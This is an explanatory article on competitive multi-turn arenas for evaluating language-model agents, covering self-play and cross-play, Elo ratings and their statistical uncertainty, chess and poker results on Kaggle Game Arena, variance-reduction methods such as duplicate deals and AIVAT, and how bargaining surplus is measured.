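# Self-play and multi-turn competitive arenas for evaluating language-model agents

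## How a competitive evaluation of language-model agents works

A competitive evaluation tests language-model agents by having them play or bargain against one another over many turns, under fixed rules, and scoring the results. A large language model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, is a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast amounts of it. Researchers call a standing environment for such matches an arena. The games include chess, poker, price negotiations and simulated businesses, and the score is the game's own result, such as a win, a chip count or a profit. Researchers use these contests to study abilities that a list of questions tests poorly, chiefly making and carrying out plans, negotiating, and checking claims before relying on them.

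### From game-playing programs to language models

Researchers tested machines with games long before language models existed. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, mostly by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Two decades later, DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero owed much of their strength to self-play, a training method in which a program plays a copy of itself, learns from the games and then plays the improved copy. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) explain in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play suits chess and Go because a learner gains almost nothing from a much weaker opponent, and a copy of itself is always about as strong as it is.

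According to *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), self-play's guarantees hold only for certain two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain equals the other's loss. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that in poker, or in games where both sides can profit, self-play can cycle through the same strategies and leave a player easy to exploit.

Language became part of competitive play with Cicero, a program from Meta that in 2022 played the negotiation game Diplomacy in ordinary English at a human level. Cicero was built for that one game, but later arenas test general-purpose models. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) had language models negotiate both with copies of themselves and with one another, and in 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for data-science competitions, opened Game Arena. Google acknowledged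 in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, the post that launched Game Arena, that specialised engines such as Stockfish would beat every leading language model "without a doubt", but the aim was to compare general models with each other. Self-play has also returned as a way to train language models, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026).

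### What competes in an arena

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to select and sequence actions from a given set of tools to reach a goal. In chess, the only tool may be a command to make a move. An agent that runs a simulated shop might have tools to order stock and set prices.

In a single-turn benchmark, a tester gives a model a question and compares its one answer with a key. The score is the share of answers that match, so 870 right out of 1,000 gives 87%. The model's answers don't affect later questions. In a match, however, a careless move on turn 12 leaves the model in a worse position on turn 13 and helps its opponent.

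*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for evaluating models with matches as well as fixed question sets. Question sets stop separating models once the best ones score near the top, and the questions can leak into training data. Matches get harder as the opponents improve, so they should stay useful for longer. Showing whether a good record at chess predicts useful work would require separate evidence.

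Each competitor combines a model with a harness, the software that shows the agent the state of the game, gives it tools and memory, and passes on its moves. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, ran 480 three-player matches in ten German-style board games and treated each entrant as a package of model version, harness, prompts, tools, memory, settings and resource budget. The harness made a difference for some models and hardly any for others. Qwen3.8-Max finished ahead of 70% of its opponents under the Qwen Code harness and 58% under OpenCode, while GPT-5.6-Sol scored about 75% under both OpenCode and Codex. In the negotiation arena *PieArena* (2026), extra scaffolding around the models lifted ERNIE-4.5 from twelfth place to seventh on deals with several issues. Rankings therefore compare whole packages, and an organiser who wants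 to credit the model has to hold the harness fixed.

### One match, move by move

In Game Arena's chess matches, for example, the referee, the program that enforces the rules and decides the result, has two parts. A specification defines what the players see, which actions they may take and how results turn into scores. An interpreter checks each move, updates the board and detects the end of the game.

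On each turn, the harness sends the model the current position, in a one-line code, and the record of all moves so far, but does not list the legal moves. The model may reason at length but must return a single move in standard notation, such as Nf3 for a knight move. The harness accepts small notation errors, like a missing sign for check. If the move is legal, the harness updates the board and sends the other model its own text. If the move is illegal, the harness replies only that it is invalid and asks again. A model that fails four times on the same turn loses the game. Otherwise play continues to checkmate or a draw, and each side scores 1, ½ or 0. Each pair of models plays 40 games, 20 with each colour, because White has a slight advantage from moving first.

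Small choices in this procedure change what the test measures. In Game Arena's poker, a second illegal action in a row carries a much lighter penalty. The harness checks for the player, or folds if there is a bet to meet, and the next hand starts as usual. The poker prompt also tells the model to maximise its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues reason that without this instruction, a model might play to protect its chips or to entertain, and a poor result would then reflect a different goal rather than weak play.

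A negotiation game needs a rule for deciding when the parties have agreed. EPFL (2024) describes one for a game in which two agents negotiate a rental agreement. Each agent writes a private note and then a public message, and the talks stop when they reach an agreement or after ten turns. An agreement is "soft" if the agents' internal positions match, and "hard" if both agents also use a fixed phrase.

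### Budgets

Every agent plays under a budget, a fixed limit on the turns, tokens, time or money it may use. A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The ten-turn negotiation limits turns, and Game Arena's poker allows 60 minutes for each action. Because providers charge by the token, limiting tokens usually limits spending too. Evaluations also set how many times an agent may retry after an illegal move, and allowing many retries hides errors that a stricter limit would penalize.

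Ratings are more informative when reported with costs, because models given the same generation limit can still spend different amounts, and evaluations don't always set the same limit for every model. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues left each provider's default generation limits in place for their first three games. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, later ran 39 models through ten games in the same arena. Average costs per turn, adjusted for differences between games, ranged from 0.13 cents for GPT-6 Luna to 27.74 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first overall, and Gemini 4 Argon ranked second at about a quarter of the cost. More computation did not always help. In one of the suite's board games, Gemini 4 Carbon used about 46,000 tokens a turn, more than twice as many as any other model, and finished last.

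Long matches are also expensive. In the evaluation by Plomecka and colleagues, an episode of 100 poker hands took about 258 model calls per side and cost $35.51. Poker made up a fifth of their episodes but 72.5% of their $1.44 million bill. This cost limits how many games an organiser can run, and so how precise the ratings can be.

### Planning, negotiation, execution and verification

Planning means choosing an action by considering its later consequences, including the opponent's replies. Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 researchers to rate how much planning each game requires, from 0, where a player can find a good move without considering what happens next, to 5, where the outcome depends on which player searches deeper. In a match, the best evidence of planning is an action that gives something up now for a larger gain several turns later. For instance, a strong player of Dots and Boxes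 will give away two boxes to force the opponent to open a longer chain. A single sacrifice may be luck, so good evidence requires a pattern across many games.

Chess allows a more systematic method. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate each side's winning chances throughout the games. The models' chances stayed roughly equal in the opening and diverged in the middle of the game, where memorised sequences run out. Better planning would explain the gap, but so would a better grasp of where the pieces are.

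In a negotiation, an agent exchanges offers and messages to reach terms with a party whose interests differ from its own and whose preferences are usually hidden. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *TERMS-Bench* that a deal, unlike a piece of mathematics or code, has no built-in test of quality, so a signed agreement is weak evidence of skill. Stronger evidence includes offers that respond to what the other side has revealed, concessions on points that matter little to the agent, and refusals of terms worse than no deal. In a bargaining game run by He, Zhou and Sap (2026) in *SocialGym*, GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half of the value being divided, and a count of completed deals would treat those acceptances as successes.

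Execution means carrying out a plan correctly to the end. A model can describe a sound plan and then lose track of it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates planning from execution by having the same model declare a plan and then act, while counting its steps, model calls and tokens. In chess, the simplest measure of execution is the rate of illegal or malformed moves. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had leading models of February 2026 all play one another. The best Gemini models averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten. In error-prone games, only 10 to 20% of the retries came early.

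Verification means checking a move, a result or someone else's claim before relying on it. An illegal move that reaches the referee also counts as a failure of verification, because the model had the position and could have tested the move first. A frequent error was a move that left the model's king in check. A correct second attempt is modest evidence of verification, since the harness had not indicated what was wrong. An agent that checks other players' claims might vote against a player whose story conflicts with earlier statements, or find the mistake in a rival's solution. In *MathDuels* (2026), where models write mathematics problems for one another, a flawed problem would suggest that the model that wrote it had not checked its work.

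Most matches test a mix of the four abilities. An agent can lose a negotiation because of a bad plan, a clumsy offer or a message that the harness cannot parse, and the final score is the same in each case, so any claim about a particular ability has to be based on the record of moves.

### Self-play and cross-play

In self-play evaluation, copies of one model fill every seat in a match, while in cross-play different models play together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning (2026)* used both for Hanabi, a card game in which all players work for a shared score. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok 3 Mini among o4-mini players tended to score in between. Self-play can rank models in Hanabi because a better team earns more points.

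In a symmetric zero-sum game, an agent's expected score against itself is always 50%, however well or badly it plays. Balduzzi and colleagues describe such a game by a function φ(v, w), the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus ½. A draw can count as half a win. Swapping the players flips the sign, so φ(v, w) = −φ(w, v). When v plays itself, this gives φ(v, v) = −φ(v, v), so φ(v, v) must be 0, which corresponds to an expected score of 50%.

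White's first move makes chess slightly asymmetric, but a model playing its copy still averages 50% if each plays White equally often. If the model scores p when it moves first, the copy scores 1 − p moving second, and the average is ½ for any p. Four in a Row is an extreme case because the first player can always force a win. Two perfect copies would score 100% moving first and 0% moving second, which averages 50%. Two programs that move at random also average 50%. Plomecka and colleagues therefore leave self-play games out of their ratings.

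The value of p measures the advantage a seat gives when the players are equally strong. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used self-play to balance Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the werewolves hidden among them. They put Gemini 3 Pro Preview in all eight seats and played 500 games under each set of rules. The villagers won 73.4% of games under the standard rules. Changes to the doctor's powers, tied votes and the order of speaking reduced that to 56.7%. These figures come from one model, and the villagers' advantage under the same rules might be larger or smaller with another.

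Cross-play results reflect both the players' skill and the advantage of the seat each one plays. He and colleagues rated ten models separately on the two sides of Resistance, a game in which players form teams for missions while hidden spies try to sabotage them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rating on the Resistance side, 1296, but a middling 1076 as a spy. Part of a gap like this may come from the game rather than the model. To measure a game's bias without relying on any model's skill, they also ran games with players that moved at random.

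Self-play also allows a controlled experiment. *Skill Issue* (2026) gave two copies of a model the same game in different languages, then swapped the roles, with 400 games each way. Only the language differs between the copies, so a win rate that consistently differs from 50% suggests that the language affects performance.

Self-play also reveals rule-breaking, because the evaluation records every illegal move regardless of who wins. The rate of illegal moves may be different against other opponents. In Game Arena's chess, it varied considerably with the opponent's strength.

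Self-play is used most in mixed-motive games, in which the players share some interests and conflict on others. Suppose two agents must divide a book and a hat. The first values the book at 6 and the hat at 4, and the second values them the other way round. Together they gain 12 if each takes its favourite, 8 if each takes the other item, and nothing if they make no deal. Because the total is not fixed, copies of one model can do better together than copies of another. *SidConArena* (2026), a trading game in which everyone can profit, uses self-play for a baseline before its mixed tournaments. A high joint total shows that copies of a model can find a good bargain with each other, but not how much of that total the model would keep against a tougher rival.

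### Elo ratings and their margin of error

Cross-play produces a table of results between pairs, and most arenas condense it into Elo ratings, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. If D is one player's rating minus the opponent's, that player's expected score, with a draw worth half a win, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

The formula predicts a score of 50% for players with equal ratings. For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, and 1/(1 + 0.562) is about 0.64, so the predicted score is 64%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%. The formula can also be rearranged to estimate the rating gap D from an observed score E: D = 400 × log₁₀(E / (1 − E)). With many players, organisers usually fit all the ratings together, choosing the set that makes the recorded results most likely.

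Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes none of them. Game Arena can therefore set its weakest chess model to zero, and a rating from one arena has no meaning in another. Including players of known quality helps to fix the scale. In their board-game arena, Zhang and colleagues added a program that moved at random, which finished ahead of 0.8% of its opponents, and a conventional search program, which finished ahead of 44.6%. That would place the search program above five of the twelve language-model entrants, though it played in separate matches. Giving each player a single rating also assumes that strength is transitive, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

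Even where the assumption holds, a rating from few games is imprecise. Suppose one model scores 64% over 100 games, with no draws. The standard error is the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 100, or 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 55% to 73%. In Elo terms, the lead could be anywhere from about 30 points, a slight edge, to about 175, a large one. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many games, so the same score over 400 games gives a lead of about 65 to 135 points.

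The calculation assumes that the games are independent. Draws make a score less variable and narrow the interval. If games repeat one another, 100 of them provide less evidence than 100 independent games would. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues saw their models choose the Sicilian Defence repeatedly, and added a second version of the test with 20 different openings. The ranking barely changed.

Their chess ratings still had intervals of about 100 points either way. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325, with a range from 1217 to 1428, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 1297, with a range from 1205 to 1405, so the tournament did not establish which was stronger. Plomecka and colleagues ran far more episodes, 147,015 across ten games, and their intervals average 14 points wide. Gemini 4 Carbon, at 424, has a clear lead of 63 points over Gemini 4 Argon, at 361, which corresponds to an expected score of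 59%. Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, at 356, are too close to separate. Neighbouring models in the middle of the table are at most 9 points apart, and a 9-point lead predicts a score of 51.3%. Distinguishing that from an even contest using only games between the two models would take about 5,700 games.

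## Chess and poker between general-purpose models

Kaggle Game Arena, which produced the ratings above, opened in August 2025 with chess as its only game. Chess isolates planning well because both players see the whole board and only their moves affect the result. The researchers who rated the arena's games for Plomecka and colleagues gave chess 4.93 out of 5 for search and planning, the highest of the ten games, and 0.47 for reasoning about hidden information.

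### From an exhibition to a standing leaderboard

The organisers began with an exhibition between eight models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the models worked from text alone, without a chess engine or other tools, and had 60 minutes for each move. The limit on illegal moves was the same as in the later matches. According to *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?*, the organisers seeded the models from preliminary matches and ran a knockout. Each match had up to four games, and the first model to reach 2.5 points advanced (Take Take Take, *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*).

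Pinhata (2025) reported in *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* that all four quarterfinals ended 4–0. OpenAI's o3 then beat o4-mini 4–0 in the semifinal and xAI's Grok 4 by the same score in the final, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. Twelve straight wins are good evidence that o3 was stronger than the three models it met. If the games were independent, they would rule out an expected score below about 78% at the 95% confidence level. The exhibition gave much less information about the other models, because an eight-player knockout tests only seven of the 28 possible pairs.

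Every model on the Game Arena leaderboard plays every other. Google announced more than a hundred matches for each pair, but the organisers later gave the figure as 40 or more, according to Chessdom. In February 2026 the arena added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf (Kelly, 2026, *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*). By November it had ten games, including checkers, Four in a Row, a bargaining game and a word-guessing game for teams. Kelly calls the platform independent, although Google owns Kaggle and enters its own models. However, Google publishes the harnesses and game records, so outsiders can check the results.

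Playing forty games for every pair becomes expensive as the number of models grows, and many of those games do not help rank the models. Plomecka and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a scheduler that uses all results so far to estimate the probability that two models are ranked in the right order. The pair keeps its full quota up to 95% confidence. The quota falls to 78% of the original at 98% confidence and to 49% at 99%. They tested the method by replaying a completed chess tournament of 18 models and 6,120 games. Using only 1,462 of the games, the scheduler identified the same top five as the full tournament in every run. Spreading the same number of games evenly over all pairs identified them in 54.5% of runs.

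The November 2026 chess table ranks 39 models. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 1648, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 1459 and GPT-6 Astra with 1437. Gemini 4 Carbon's expected score against Gemini 3.8 Flash is 75%. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth, with 1315. o3, which won the exhibition fifteen months earlier, is seventeenth with 931, and its expected score against Gemini 4 Carbon is less than 2%.

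Longer reasoning explains little of the models' ranking. Grok 4.7 used the most tokens in the table, about 30,000 a turn, and ranked nineteenth, while Claude Fable 5.2 used about 2,200. Gemini 3.7 Flash cost 1.19 cents a turn and GPT-6 Astra cost 30.67 cents, but their ratings have overlapping margins of error.

### Illegal moves, blunders and engines

A low chess rating can reflect losing track of the position as well as bad planning, so it matters how the games end. The Spectator reported that most games in the exhibition ended in checkmate rather than disqualification, though it found the quality of play "woeful". For the February 2026 tournament, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report retry counts, which give an upper limit on forfeits. Each forfeit uses up three retries, so the best Gemini models, which averaged fewer than 0.2 retries a game, can have forfeited at most one game in 15.

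That ceiling is useless for the weakest models, which often needed more than ten retries a game, but their forfeit rate can still be roughly estimated. A chess game in the arena lasts about 42 turns a side. If a fifth of a model's attempts were illegal, whatever the position, it would need about ten retries a game. It would fail four times in a row on 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of its turns, and so forfeit about 6.5% of its games. If 30% of its attempts were illegal, it would forfeit 29%. Real errors probably cluster, because a model that overlooks a pinned piece once is likely to overlook it again, and clustering would produce more forfeits for the same number of retries. Forfeits probably matter little at the top of the table but could matter a good deal at the bottom.

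*ChessBench* (2026), a paper signed "Claude.ai", attributes illegal moves to a failure to keep track of the board. Its main evidence is an experiment in which giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. This does not establish the diagnosis, because a model could know where every piece stands and still fail to work out which moves the rules allow. Even when it only had to copy a move from the list, the model failed 27% of the time, which suggests a further problem. Models in Game Arena see the position on every turn, so they have to read the board correctly but need not remember it.

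Blunders, single moves that ruin a good position, are harder to count. In the Stockfish analysis by Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues, the weaker models' average winning chances decline steadily after the opening. This decline could come from slow positional drift or from blunders at different points in different games. If a model loses its queen on move 18 in one game and on move 31 in another, the average over a hundred such games is also a smooth slope. The distribution of losses in winning chances per move would separate the two explanations. A few very large drops in each game would indicate blunders, while many small ones would indicate weak planning.

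Comparisons with chess engines are loose. Google's statement that Stockfish would beat every leading model dates from August 2025, and the November table contains no engine. Chessdom reports a record rating above 3700 for Stockfish, but that number and Gemini 4 Carbon's 1648 are on different scales. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues linked the scales by matching models against Stockfish at several reduced skill levels, and they warn that the estimate is less reliable outside the range those levels cover. The rating gap can be measured when a model wins some games and loses others against a weakened engine, but a model that loses all 40 games to the full engine might trail by 450 points or by 2,000.

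Kelly contrasts chess engines, which evaluate millions of positions a second, with language models, which use pattern recognition and something like intuition to narrow the search. Kelly cites references to piece mobility, pawn structure and king safety in the models' written reasoning as evidence that they reason strategically. This evidence is weak, because chess books are full of these terms and a model can produce them even when they played no part in its choice of move.

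### Memorised openings

A common objection to chess as a test is that models have been trained on millions of games and may be repeating them. The Stockfish analysis showed even positions in the opening, and models made few illegal moves early in games, both of which fit this explanation.

The same evidence also limits the objection, because if the models are level after the opening, memorised openings do not explain the gap between the best and the worst. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues' second test, with 20 openings, supports the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemini 3 Pro Preview swapped first and second place, with scores of 1263 and 1253, and o3 stayed third with 934.

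However, the 20 openings do little to rule out memorisation. Each consists of one move by White and one by Black, and the organisers chose the most popular ones on Lichess, a large chess site. A model that has memorised the Sicilian Defence has very likely memorised the other popular replies too. The test shows that the ranking does not depend on a single opening, but testing planning without memory requires positions that hardly anyone has written about.

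Chess960 shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 starting arrangements, which makes most opening theory useless while the pieces move as usual. Epoch AI uses chess puzzles, giving a model a single position and up to a million output tokens to analyse it, and can generate harder positions as models improve. Puzzles test look-ahead directly, but they can't show whether a model would keep up the same quality for 40 moves.

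Another way to test whether a model relies on memory is to change the board, provided the change leaves the problem intact. Lichess hosts a discussion of a study in which ChatGPT's evaluations were far off when the researchers rotated the position by 90 degrees. Pawns move in only one direction, so a rotated position is a different problem unless the rules rotate with it, and the errors may not show a failure to plan in an unfamiliar setting. A left-to-right reflection would be cleaner, because once neither side can castle, every legal move has a mirror image that is exactly as good. A model should play equally well in both versions if it calculates, but worse in the reflected one if it recalls patterns. Stockfish could grade both sets of moves, and the size of the drop would measure how much the model relies on memory.

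The arena's other games provide a rougher test. In Lines of Action, a board game, each player tries to join all their pieces into one connected group. Like chess, it has no chance or hidden information, but far fewer people have written about it. Only three of the researchers knew the game well enough to rate its planning demand, which they put at 4.67. If chess ratings measured general planning alone, the two games' rankings should be similar. Gemini 4 Carbon leads both, but Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from second in chess to seventeenth in Lines of Action, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from sixth to twenty-fifth, while Claude Opus 5 rises from twenty-sixth to sixth.

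A good part of what the chess table measures is therefore specific to chess, which makes a chess rating a poor guide to how well a model plans elsewhere. Chess-specific knowledge can still be real skill rather than memorised openings. Human masters also recognise thousands of chess patterns that are of no use in other games.

### What poker adds

Poker players, unlike chess players, can't see the full state of the game. Game Arena uses heads-up (two-player) no-limit Texas Hold'em. Each player gets two private cards, and the dealer reveals five shared cards in three stages, with betting before and after each stage. In each hand, one player must post a small blind and the other a big blind, and they swap these forced bets from hand to hand. The big blind is twice the small blind and serves as the unit for counting chips. A player can win a hand by showing the better cards or by betting until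 the opponent folds. The researchers rated poker 4.93 for reasoning about hidden information and 4.07 for reasoning about other players, but 2.93 for planning.

Because poker hides cards, players can bluff by betting with a weak hand. If the pot holds 10 chips and a player bets 10 more, the opponent must pay 10 for a chance to win 20, so calling breaks even if one bet in three is a bluff. A player who never bluffs earns little from strong hands because the opponent can fold, while one who bluffs half the time loses money to an opponent who always calls. Good play therefore involves choosing unpredictably between actions in the right proportions, a skill that chess hardly tests.

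In their harness, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues tell models to start from this balanced style and depart from it when the opponent has a weakness to exploit. To expose such weaknesses, the organisers group the hands into episodes of 100, show each model the full record of the episode so far, and reveal both players' private cards after every hand, including successful bluffs that would stay secret in an ordinary game. Each player starts every hand with 100 big blinds, so an early lucky win gives no advantage later. The models choose every action themselves, whereas in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues ran a tournament between poker programs that models had written.

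The first poker results, from February 2026, were very different from the chess rankings. GPT-5.2, fourth in chess, won 46.6 big blinds per 100 hands, the usual measure of success in poker, ahead of o3 with 29.7 and Grok 4 with 27.1. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the chess leader, lost 15.2 and came eighth of ten. GPT-5 mini lost 94.9, more than a player who folded every hand, who would lose at most 75 in blinds.

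Betting patterns may partly explain the results. As the big blind facing a raise, GPT-5.2 folded only 7.6% of its hands, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview folded 43.8%. Folding that often is expensive against a single opponent. But aggression alone doesn't explain the results. When first to act, GPT-5.2 raised with 91.7% of its hands and won the most, while GPT-5 mini raised with 98.3% and lost the most. The difference between their results must come mainly from how they played later in the hand.

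### How many hands a result needs

Chance makes all of these figures uncertain. For n independent hands with a standard deviation of σ big blinds per hand, the 95% margin of error on the average result is 1.96σ/√n. Suppose that σ is 10 and that one model's true edge is 0.1 big blinds a hand, or 10 per 100 hands. The margin shrinks to the size of the edge when

n = (1.96 × 10 / 0.1)² = 196² ≈ 38,400 hands.

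With 38,400 hands, the measured edge will fall below the true edge half the time, and the interval will then include zero. An 80% chance of detecting the edge requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which raises the number of hands to 78,400. At the arena's average cost of $35.51 per 100 hands, 38,400 hands between one pair of models cost about $13,600.

The formula also shows that a short tournament can establish little. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues mention PokerBattle, a 2025 online event with about 3,800 hands per model. With the same standard deviation, its margin would be about 32 big blinds per 100 hands, more than the gap between first and fourth place in Game Arena's table. Game Arena played 20,000 hands per pair of models, which gives a margin of about 14 for a single match-up, and 180,000 hands per model, which gives a margin of less than 5 for a model's overall result.

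The margins that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report are mostly wider than that. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's margin is about 4 and Grok 4's is 12. If the hands were independent, these would correspond to standard deviations of roughly 9 and 26 big blinds. Playing style is a likely cause of the difference, because Grok 4 answered 56.7% of raises with a bigger raise, which builds large pots, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview did so 6% of the time. For a player like Grok 4, the 38,400 hands needed would rise to about 260,000.

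### Duplicate deals and AIVAT

Game Arena uses duplicate deals to remove some of the luck from each hand, which reduces the margin of error with fewer hands than would otherwise be needed. The organisers shuffle the cards for 100 hands in advance, and the two models play the sequence twice, swapping seats and cards the second time. Suppose model A holds two aces against two kings and wins 60 big blinds. In the second round, model B has the aces and wins 45. Model A's net gain of 15 gives some indication of how the two played the hand, whereas the original 60 mostly reflected the aces.

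A's result is e + L + u the first time and e − L + v the second, where e is A's edge, L is the luck of the deal, and u and v are the remaining noise. Averaging the two results cancels L. If the deal accounted for half of the variance, the number of hands needed would fall from 38,400 to 19,200. In practice L doesn't cancel completely, because the same cards lead to different situations as soon as the models bet differently, and by the fiftieth hand each model is also reacting to a different history. Duplicate deals are standard in tournaments between poker programs, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues believe they were the first to use them for language models. The method suits models well because a model that starts each episode afresh cannot recognise repeated cards, as a person might.

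AIVAT, a method from research on poker programs, goes further by correcting for luck within a hand. It requires an estimate of how much each situation is worth to a player. Whenever chance intervenes, the method compares the value of what happened with the average value of everything that could have happened, and subtracts the difference from the final result:

adjusted result = result − Σ (value after the event − average value over all possible events).

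Suppose two players have each put 40 big blinds into the pot and one card is still to come. Model A wins with a quarter of the remaining cards, so its position is worth ¼ × 40 − ¾ × 40 = −20 big blinds. If a winning card comes, A wins 40, which is 60 more than expected, and subtracting that 60 gives an adjusted result of −20. If a losing card comes, A loses 40, which is 20 worse than expected, and adding back that 20 also gives −20. The adjusted result therefore reflects A's position before the last card, regardless of which card comes.

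The corrections average out to zero as long as the probabilities are right and the value estimates do not depend on how the hand turns out, so the method is unbiased even when the estimates are poor. Poor estimates just remove less of the noise. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so cutting the standard deviation from 10 big blinds to 3 would reduce 38,400 hands to about 3,500.

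AIVAT can treat a player's choices in the same way if that player's strategy is known exactly. If a program bluffs with a certain hand a third of the time, whether it bluffs on a given occasion is also luck from the opponent's point of view. This correction is easy to apply when a language model plays a conventional poker program, which can list its probabilities for every action. Language models don't provide such a list, so when two of them play each other, an arena could correct for the cards but not for the players' decisions.

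*GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses AIVAT in this more favourable setting. Language models play against GTO Wizard AI, which approximates a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. The program beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands. In the first results, every language model played far below the program's level.

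By May 2026 some of the gap had closed. Wizwand's *Heads-up No-Limit Texas Hold'em on GTOWizard HUNL* (2026), a table from a benchmark-tracking site, lists Slumbot at 194. That matches Slumbot's known loss if the unit is a thousandth of a big blind per hand, which would be 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. On that reading, Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than Slumbot, at 22.3 big blinds per 100 hands, and GPT-5.5 lost less, at 13.2. With an add-on called PokerSkill, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7. A rule-based version of PokerSkill with no language model lost 13.2, the same as GPT-5.5 without the add-on.

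A fixed equilibrium program provides a stable baseline, which an arena of changing models lacks. But it does not adapt to exploit an opponent's mistakes, so a model with an obvious habit, such as never bluffing on the last card, may lose little to it and a great deal to a rival that does adapt.

### Poker standings in November 2026

The newest poker table from Plomecka and colleagues covers 28 models and uses Elo ratings instead of big blinds. GPT-6 Astra leads with 439, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 417 and GPT-5.5 with 412, but all three margins of error overlap. Some models rank very differently in chess and poker. The weakest model in each column is rated zero.

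| Model | Chess rating (place of 39) | Poker rating (place of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 (3rd) | 439 (1st) |
| GPT-5.5 | 1245 (9th) | 412 (3rd) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 701 (25th) | 366 (7th) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 (38th) | 352 (12th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1315 (7th) | 187 (27th) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1343 (6th) | 0 (28th) |

The poker ratings lie much closer together than the chess ratings, in large part because of luck. Each episode of 100 hands counts as one win, draw or loss. With the figures from the earlier example, the better model gains an average of 10 big blinds per episode, with a standard deviation of 100. It therefore wins only about 54% of episodes, which corresponds to a lead of 28 Elo points. A small gap in poker ratings can thus reflect a substantial difference in winnings.

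A rating based on episodes rather than chips would also favour players who win small amounts often. In February, Grok 4 finished third on chips but had a winning record against only three of its nine opponents. Its total came from a few very large wins, including 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini lost more chips overall than any other model, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

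The poker data end on 8 October, before several of the strongest models arrived. Gemini 4 Carbon, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.2, the top three in the arena's overall ranking, have not played poker, so their overall ratings are based on the other nine games.

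## Bargaining over prices and terms

Both sides can gain from a negotiation, unlike in chess or poker, because either can refuse a deal. The result has two parts, the size of the joint gain and how it is divided, and a single score can hide one of them.

### Reservation prices and surplus

A party's reservation price is the worst price it should accept, given what it would have without a deal. Suppose an item costs a seller 40 to make and is worth 60 to a buyer. If neither has another trading partner, their reservation prices are 40 and 60, and any price in between benefits both. A party's surplus is its gain compared with no deal. At price p, the seller's surplus is p − 40 and the buyer's is 60 − p, so at 52 the seller gains 12 and the buyer gains 8.

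The total surplus is 20 at every price, so haggling only moves it from one side to the other. Negotiation researchers call this claiming value. Creating value means enlarging the total, which usually requires several issues that the two sides value differently, like the book and the hat in the earlier example.

*PieArena*, whose scenarios come from negotiation courses for business students, measures each party's share of the surplus separately from the deal's efficiency. If the parties' surpluses are s₁ and s₂, the total is P = s₁ + s₂ and the first party's share is s₁/P. The efficiency is P/P*, where P* is the largest total the scenario allows. If the agents split the book and the hat so that each gets the item it values less, the total is 8 of a possible 12. The efficiency is then 67%, even though the shares are equal.

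When price is the only issue, self-play cannot measure claiming. If copies of one model take both seats, the average over the two seats is

((p − 40) + (60 − p)) / 2 = 10

for any price. Whatever the model gives away as the seller, it collects as the buyer. If only 80% of games end in a deal and the rest are worth nothing, the average falls to 8. The score shows how often the copies agree, and nothing about how well either would bargain with a rival.

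Cross-play can show which of two models bargains better. Suppose an item costs the seller 40 and is worth 60 to the buyer. If model A sells to model B at 52 and buys from B at 44, A gains 12 and 16, an average of 14, while B gains 8 and 4, an average of 6.

### Bargaining with a copy and with a rival

Tim Davidson and colleagues used both designs in *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations*, the source of the earlier example of a ten-turn rental negotiation. Each pair of agents had to settle one or two issues, and each agent had a private table showing what every possible outcome was worth to it. Agents scored zero if they failed to settle every issue. To qualify, a model had to reach at least one deal with a copy of itself in ten games, which Meta's LLaMA 2 models failed to do.

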